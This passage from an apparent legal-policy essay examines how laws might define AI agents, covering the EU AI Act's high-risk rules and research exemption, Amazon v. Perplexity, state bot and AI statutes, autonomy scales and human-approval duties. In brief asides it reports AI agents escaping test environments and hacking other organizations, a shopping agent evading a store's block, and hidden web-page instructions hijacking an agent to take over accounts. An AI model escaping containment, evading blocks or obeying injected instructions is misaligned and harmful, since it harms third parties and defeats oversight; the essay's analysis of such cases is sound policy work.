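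Osmond and Jego's criticism of "intended purpose" is stronger. An agent works out its own steps, so its provider cannot list them all in advance. But they go too far in calling every intermediate action unforeseeable, since they also write that an agent's instructions and tools strictly limit it. A provider that gives an agent access to email can foresee that the agent will send some bad emails, but may not foresee that a customer's vague request will lead it to evaluate job applicants.

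They also argue that the Act's division between providers and deployers stops working when one company supplies a model and another adds the loop and the tools. The Act partly addresses this, because a company that turns another firm's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. Gardhouse and colleagues add that, under the 2026 amendments, the original provider then has to share technical documents and known limitations, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. They still see a serious practical problem, because the model's maker knows the model best while the deployer knows how people use the agent.

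The Act also regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. The maker of a model with "systemic risk" has to assess and reduce that risk even if no agent built on the model is high-risk. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in classifying it as a systemic risk. These duties cover some of the dangers that Annex III misses, but only for the most capable models.

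### Late guidance and later deadlines

*High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission was due to publish its guidelines on high-risk systems by February 2, 2026. The draft appeared on May 19, and consultation ran until July 23. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The final version will not bind courts, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means.

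The draft discusses agents only briefly, mostly to explain that linked components count as one system. The Commission describes its wider views on agents as "only preliminary". The Digital Omnibus added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, and it doesn't define the term.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for Annex III uses such as recruitment will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from August 2, 2028. Until the rules apply to it, the furniture chain's agent is an AI system with a high-risk purpose but is not subject to any of the high-risk requirements, including effective oversight.

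The rules will cover a system already on the market on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor could therefore avoid the duties by selling the recruitment agent in November 2027 and not significantly changing its design afterwards. That may be hard, since vendors often replace the model inside an agent, and they will probably argue about whether a new model is a significant change in design.

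### Does the Act cover tests before release?

An agent can also cause harm before anyone sells it. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This exemption became important in 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organizations' systems.

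By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) adds that some lawyers think the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A developer whose simulation was accidentally connected to the internet could argue that it never ran such a trial, even if its agent broke into a real company's computers. On this reading, the Act's rules for real-world trials apply to a company that carefully plans one but not to a company that loses control of a simulation. The definition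 gives this reading some support, although the result is strange.

The Commission can also argue that the exemption covers only testing before release, so it should not protect tests of a model that is already on the market. Some duties also begin before release. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. The exemption therefore cannot cover everything a developer does before release, but this does not establish that the Act covers a failed test.

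On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026).

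## How could a law define an AI agent so that a token human does not defeat it?

In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over software that shops for people. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, contains an AI agent called the Assistant. A customer can give it a single instruction, such as to buy a pack of batteries, and it will search Amazon's store, compare products and place the order through the customer's account. The companies disagreed about who was visiting the store.

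Amazon regarded Perplexity's agent as a separate visitor that had to identify itself. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as Google's Chrome browser. According to the letter, Amazon blocked the agent in August 2025, and Perplexity released a version that got around the block within 24 hours. Amazon alleged in its complaint that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer".

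Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that browsers often imitate one another because websites disable features for browsers they don't recognize. Even Chrome's identification text contains the names of rival products. That explains why Comet might present itself as Chrome, but it is a weaker excuse for not identifying the agent after Amazon asked.

Perplexity replied that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

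Perplexity's blog post about the dispute, reproduced in Sneos' *intelligent reply to Perplexity cofounder blog post* (2025), called software a tool "like a wrench" but added that it was "also becoming labor". Unlike a wrench, an employee can run an errand alone. But both comparisons support the point Perplexity needed to make, that the software works for the customer.

### Who entered the store?

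In March 2026 the trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts. Customers had allowed the agent in, but the judge thought Amazon's refusal decided the matter. The Ninth Circuit paused the order a week later. At the hearing in June, Judge Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to an account on Stockopedia. He suggested that a customer might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers.

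The Ninth Circuit set the order aside on August 4, 2026. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot be the "whoever" that accesses a computer. In their view, the customer gained access with the Assistant's help.

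Calling the Assistant a tool does not establish whether it is Perplexity's tool or the customer's, so the judges also looked at how it works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that this arrangement distinguished the case from an earlier one in which a company's own systems had caused messages to be sent directly on Facebook.

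The judges also found that the Assistant could not work wholly independently, since it needed direction from the customer and instructions from those servers. But every machine that somebody has to start needs direction from a person, and the need for instructions from servers shows only that one piece of software depends on another.

Another reason for the ruling was that Amazon's theory could have made customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges thought Congress was unlikely to have intended this, and applied the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal laws in favor of the accused. This is a good reason to read a hacking law narrowly, but a poor guide to reading a consumer or safety law that carries no criminal penalties for users.

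The opinion is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Cooley warns that the result could change if a company controlled its agent more closely or if its servers contacted the website directly. A court might therefore treat an identical agent differently if it ran in a data center instead of on the customer's laptop, even if neither the customer nor the store noticed a difference. Developers now have a legal reason to route traffic through the customer's computer.

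The Ninth Circuit left its August ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint later that month. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. In August the appeals court decided only who would probably win, so new facts about the servers could matter a great deal.

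Amazon has also turned to contract law, an option the Ninth Circuit expressly left open. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse and told Muse's users that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the store's conditions of use.

### One instruction and one click

The Ninth Circuit held that a customer who typed one request had accessed every page the AI agent opened. That ruling looks like the opposite of *Duran*, where the Second Circuit held that an employee who clicked once to text a whole list had not dialed the numbers.

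Both decisions can be right because the TCPA's autodialer limits depend on how a call was made, whereas the hacking law depends on who entered the computer. A fully automated act can still legally belong to a person. The plaintiff in *Duran* could sue the nightclub because it was responsible for its texts, even though software dialed them.

A law on AI agents would cover hardly any of them if it treated an action as not automated whenever it could be attributed to the user, because nearly every agent has a user who asked for something.

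Treating the user as the actor also affects who takes the blame. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not liable. A customer who typed one sentence about batteries may not know which pages the agent opened or what it agreed to. That customer could become a token human who takes the blame in the developer's place, much like a driver held responsible for a car that software is steering.

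### What existing statutes say about the human

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means used independently to start an action or respond to one "without review or action by an individual". A purchasing program might fall outside this definition if an employee approves every order. But a token human is a problem mainly when a definition brings burdens, and companies have little reason to avoid this one, because the Act confirms that electronic agents can form binding contracts even when nobody reviews what they do.

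California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts "are not the result of a person". If an employee clicks to publish each message that an AI system has written, the company can argue that every post resulted from a person.

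Utah's disclosure law for generative AI, passed in 2024 and revised in 2025, has a similar weakness. Its definition covers systems that produce unscripted, humanlike output "with limited or no human oversight". The furniture chain could pay somebody to watch 20 customer chats at once and claim that this was more than limited oversight. A judge might reject the claim, but would first have to decide how much attention one person can give to 20 conversations.

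Two later state laws avoid this problem. California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53 of 2025, describes AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", much like Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act. The definition in Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also from 2025, doesn't mention autonomy. Neither definition singles out agents, so each law has to narrow its duties in other ways.

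| Law | Words about the human or autonomy | Could an approval click take software outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | "without review or action by an individual" | Probably, but companies gain little from it |
| California bot law | "not the result of a person" | Possibly |
| Utah generative AI law | "limited or no human oversight" | Possibly |
| California SB 53 | "varies in its level of autonomy" | No |
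| Texas AI law | None | No |

Another California law, AB 316, uses the idea of autonomy without defining it. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law needs no definition because it takes away the benefit of calling a system autonomous. It doesn't address a company that instead blames the employee who clicked "approve".

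Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach and to decide in advance which steps need human approval. Because approval is one of the precautions it recommends, adding an approver doesn't take a system outside the framework. However, the framework is voluntary, so companies have much less reason to try to avoid it than to avoid a statute with penalties.

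### Defining an agent by how it is built

A legislature could define an AI agent by its software, without mentioning human involvement. The definition might cover any AI model that works in the loop Osmond and Jego describe, but it would have to omit their phrase "minimal human intervention" and Gardhouse and colleagues' phrase "with only limited human oversight". These phrases do no harm in an academic article, where nobody gains by falling outside the definition, but in a law they could let someone avoid regulation by adding a token human.

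A definition without those phrases would cover a coding agent whether its user approves every command or none. An inspector could check the design before the agent harmed anyone, and a judge would not have to determine what the user was thinking.

This approach has the same weakness as the number generator in the 1991 autodialer definition, because it would write a design that is common today into law. A developer could have the model write a complete program for buying the batteries, then run that program without calling the model again. The store would receive the same order, but there would be no loop and perhaps, legally, no agent.

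The definition would also cover trivial software, such as an assistant that looks up the weather and tries a second website when the first is down. It would miss a simple program that texts 10,000 people from a list. That matters less if other laws deal with mass texting, because a law on agents need not cover every harmful machine.

### Levels based on what the user does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents into five levels by the user's role. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts these levels to regulated work such as deciding permit applications.

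| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person gives a command and the agent does one specific subtask |
| 2 | Collaborator | The person and the agent work on the task together |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the planning and checks the direction with the person |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work but pauses for approval before consequential actions |
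| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone while the person monitors it and can step in |

A law could impose more duties at higher levels. That would avoid the all-or-nothing result of the autodialer definition, under which the furniture chain owed either $5 million or nothing. It would also reward companies that keep people closely involved. The levels describe a design choice rather than the model's ability, so a very capable model can run at level 1.

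But the scale depends on the human's role, which is what a company can most easily fake. An employee who clicks "send" on each of 10,000 prepared texts is an operator (level 1) if the click counts as a command, but an approver (level 4) if the software had already settled everything. The dispute over Hilton's clicker agents was also about how to describe the click.

The levels also describe the user's intended role, not how well the user performs it. A manager who approves 1,000 rejections without reading them is still an approver. If level 5 carried heavy duties, a company could avoid them by adding an approval button, which would move its agent to level 4.

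Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates", which would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. Outside certification would be harder to game than letting companies classify their own agents. But the certifier would probably examine the software before customers used it, so it couldn't know whether the furniture chain's manager would have five seconds or half an hour for each application.

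### Measuring more than the human's part

Safin and Balta add a second scale for what an agent can access and change. At the lowest level, it can only reason about text that somebody gives it. At higher levels, it can use safe internal tools, then read outside sources, then make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft. At the highest level, it can make payments, submit official filings and take other actions that are hard to reverse.

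Two of their examples show why a law needs to consider more than the human's role. One agent continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries on an internal page without anyone's approval. The other updates official records or sends formal notices, but only when a person triggers each step. A law based only on human involvement would treat the first agent as more dangerous, even though its mistakes are usually easier to correct.

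They also point out that approval does not make an action reversible. A payment is as hard to recover when someone approved it carelessly as when no one approved it. This helps in drafting a law, because a company can't change the consequences of an action by assigning someone to approve it.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. Adding a token approver might lower a system's autonomy score but would not change the other three.

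These profiles would help a regulator decide which agents to inspect first, but they are harder to turn into a legal threshold. Five levels on each of four dimensions give 625 possible profiles, and a legislature would have to say which of them required a license or an audit. Companies would argue over scores near the threshold, and a small developer might need an expert just to learn whether the law applied.

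### Regulating the act instead of the machine

In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) doubt that a good legal definition of a robot or AI exists. They argue that even careful definitions soon become too broad, too narrow or irrelevant, and that laws should where possible "regulate verbs, not nouns". They consider California's bot law too broad, for example. It may also be too narrow to cover a bot when an employee clicks to publish each post.

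The federal Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 shows how a law can prohibit an act without relying on a definition of a bot. It bars anyone, whether or not they use software, from getting around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. A scalper therefore does not escape the prohibition by having a person click each time.

Under a similar rule for online stores, a court hearing the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity would have asked whether Perplexity's August 2025 update evaded a protected restriction. It could have ignored whether the Assistant was more like a tool or an employee. Legislators would still have to decide which restrictions deserve protection, because a law that protected every block would let a store outlaw any browser it disliked.

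Conduct rules work less well when a rule exists because a machine is involved. A law that requires telling people they are talking to AI has to define AI. A limit on mass texting could apply equally to people and machines, but it would then cover a hundred volunteers who each text a hundred neighbors by hand.

Casey and Lemley prefer that courts use functional criteria to decide case by case when the law must tell robots from people. If a fixed definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and to keep it temporary. Case-by-case decisions would have much the same benefits and drawbacks as the phrase "substantial human intervention". The FCC's experience gives mixed support for leaving definitions to regulators, since the agency adapted its interpretation as dialers changed but also adopted the one that covered every smartphone.

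In a related argument about the EU AI Act, Gardhouse and colleagues say that rules built around separate models or systems will probably miss risks that arise only when agents are used in real settings. This is a reason to pay attention to what agents do, but a regulator still needs to know whose software to inspect before anything goes wrong.

### Six cases

The table applies the four approaches to six examples. The last column assumes laws against bulk marketing without consent, unexplained refusals of credit, unauthorized purchases and damage to other people's data.

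| Case | Built as an agent? | User's role | Several dimensions | Conduct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim taps Jane's name in a contact list | No | Operator, if the scale applies at all | Low on all | Not covered |
| An employee clicks once for each of 10,000 texts | No, unless a model runs the campaign | Operator or approver | Narrow task, wide effect | Covered without consent |
| A coding agent asks permission for each command | Yes | Approver | General, with potentially large effects | Covered if it damages others' data |
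| A shopping agent gets one instruction | Yes | Observer, or approver if it asks before paying | Fairly autonomous, modest effects | Covered if it buys something unauthorized |
| Software scores a loan and an employee reviews it | No | Approver, if the scale applies at all | Narrow task, serious effect | Covered if the lender gives no reasons |
| An agent runs a business unattended | Yes | Observer | Probably high on most | Covered for any of these acts |

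None of these approaches treats Jim's text as a problem, which improves on the FCC's 2015 position. The role-based scale is least certain about one-click-per-text sending, which caused so much trouble under the TCPA. A structural definition works well for the coding agent and the shopping agent because permission prompts don't change how it classifies them. It doesn't cover the loan score, so a law on automated decisions would have to.

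Conduct rules protect people in all the harmful cases, but mostly after the harm has happened. On their own, they would not require anyone to test the unattended agent before it started spending money.

A statute could combine these approaches. It could define an agent by its structure and add that the software remains an agent whether or not a person starts it, approves its actions or monitors it. This addition resembles the European rule for trading algorithms, under which approving an order doesn't make it manual. Human involvement could then affect which duties apply, but not whether the law applies.

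### Deciding which acts need a person

If the law requires approval, it has to specify which actions need it. A shopping agent might take 40 steps to buy batteries, 39 of which might be searches, page loads and changes to a basket. A customer asked to approve all 40 would probably stop reading the requests. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many approval requests. A single request before payment, showing the product, seller, price and delivery date, would give the customer something worth checking.

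Safin and Balta distinguish two ways of involving a person. A checkpoint always stops the agent at a set step, while escalation lets the agent decide when it needs help. Checkpoints suit legal rules better because an inspector can verify that one exists. Escalation saves time, but it fails when the agent doesn't detect its own mistake. Hidden instructions on a web page could also mislead the agent into treating a problem as normal. Educated Guesswork describes how researchers used such an attack on Comet to take over a user's Perplexity account and extract the user's email.

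Judging acts one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many small acts, such as sending 10,000 unwanted texts. An agent could spend €4,000 while staying below a €50 approval limit by placing a hundred orders of €40. The law would need to count related acts together, as the 2019 robocall bill did with its "series of calls".

For mass messages, one careful approval may be a better check than thousands of clicks. An employee could spend an hour checking the customer list, the consent records and the message, and then send everything at once. Under *Glasser* and the FCC bureau's reasoning, separate clicks could help a sender more than that hour of review. A law about consequential acts could reverse this by treating the whole campaign as the act that needs review.

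### Who proves it, and with what?

As in the 2019 robocall bill, the party claiming that a person controlled the system should usually have to prove it. If a statute puts this burden on the "operator", it should define the word carefully. In the Amazon dispute, a customer runs the browser, but Perplexity decides how the Assistant works and receives its screenshots. Putting the burden on the customer would be unfair and would produce little evidence. A statute could instead put it on the business that designed or controls the approval process.

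The business could meet this burden only with logs. A useful log would show what the agent proposed, what the person saw, when they responded and what happened next. Unlike New York's hiring law, the statute should require records even from a company that considers its human involvement meaningful.

Logs can put privacy at risk, because a complete record of a shopping agent's work could include pictures of a customer's orders, address and payment details. In its 2025 letter, Amazon complained that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Storing only a list of actions would reduce the privacy risk but might not show whether the customer saw the price before clicking. A law could require full records to be kept only for a short time, or only for the consequential steps.

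A regulator could then ask for evidence that the reviews worked. The most direct measurable sign of token involvement is the share of planted errors that a reviewer catches. Setting a passing score is hard because small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80 percent, the reviewer's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. If the reviewer catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 74 to 85 percent. A large bank could run a test of that size, but a shop with three employees could not, so small businesses might need a different rule, such as a minimum review time and a limit on cases per hour.

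### Duties that stay whatever the human does

The surest protection against a token human is to impose some duties regardless of human involvement, so that a company cannot avoid them by hiring someone to click "approve". These duties could include keeping basic logs, providing a working way to stop the agent and answering for the damage it causes. AB 316 does part of this by preventing defendants from blaming an autonomous machine. A legislature could also bar companies from shifting blame to a reviewer who lacked the time, information or authority to refuse.

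A duty for agents to identify themselves is more contentious. It would give Amazon most of what it asked for in 2025 and make the debate about tools and visitors much less important. A store that knows an agent is shopping can look for signs that someone has hijacked it, but can also block it. Amazon defends blocking by comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

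Educated Guesswork takes the customer's side, noting that Amazon sells prominent places in its search results and that an agent could ignore these and rank products as the customer prefers. The Ninth Circuit also thought that banning Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice". A legislature could require agents to identify themselves and separately limit the reasons a store may refuse them, but it would then be regulating competition as well as safety.

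### The cost to harmless tools and careful companies

A definition that ignores human involvement will cover many harmless tools. Someone who asks an agent to sort holiday photos would be using a regulated system, and so might a blind person whose browser agent fills in a train booking. If the agent had to identify itself, the railway company might learn something about the passenger's disability.

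Legislators can reduce this problem by limiting the duties to agents that businesses supply or use to contact people, spend money, enter others' systems or affect someone's rights. Florida similarly protected ordinary smartphone users by confining its law to sales calls. A minimum volume would help too, although companies might divide their agents among subsidiaries to stay below it. The CFTC had to add a clause against that when it proposed a threshold for trading firms.

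Companies that supervise their agents well object instead to a law that imposes the same duties however good the review is. Under such a law, the furniture chain has no legal reason to pay a manager for 50 hours of careful reading when spending five seconds on each approval takes 83 minutes in total. It might even dismiss the manager, since removing the review would not add any duties.

A second group of duties could restore the reward. Suppose the chain must normally pay for a yearly outside audit of its recruitment agent, but only for one every three years if it proves in a test that its reviewers catch most planted errors. If it failed, it would pay for two more audits over those three years, a much smaller penalty than $500 for every message it had ever sent, so it would have less reason either to fake the reviews or to improve them. If an audit costs €20,000, passing saves about €13,000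 a year, which the chain will compare with the manager's wages for the extra 48 hours and the cost of running the test.
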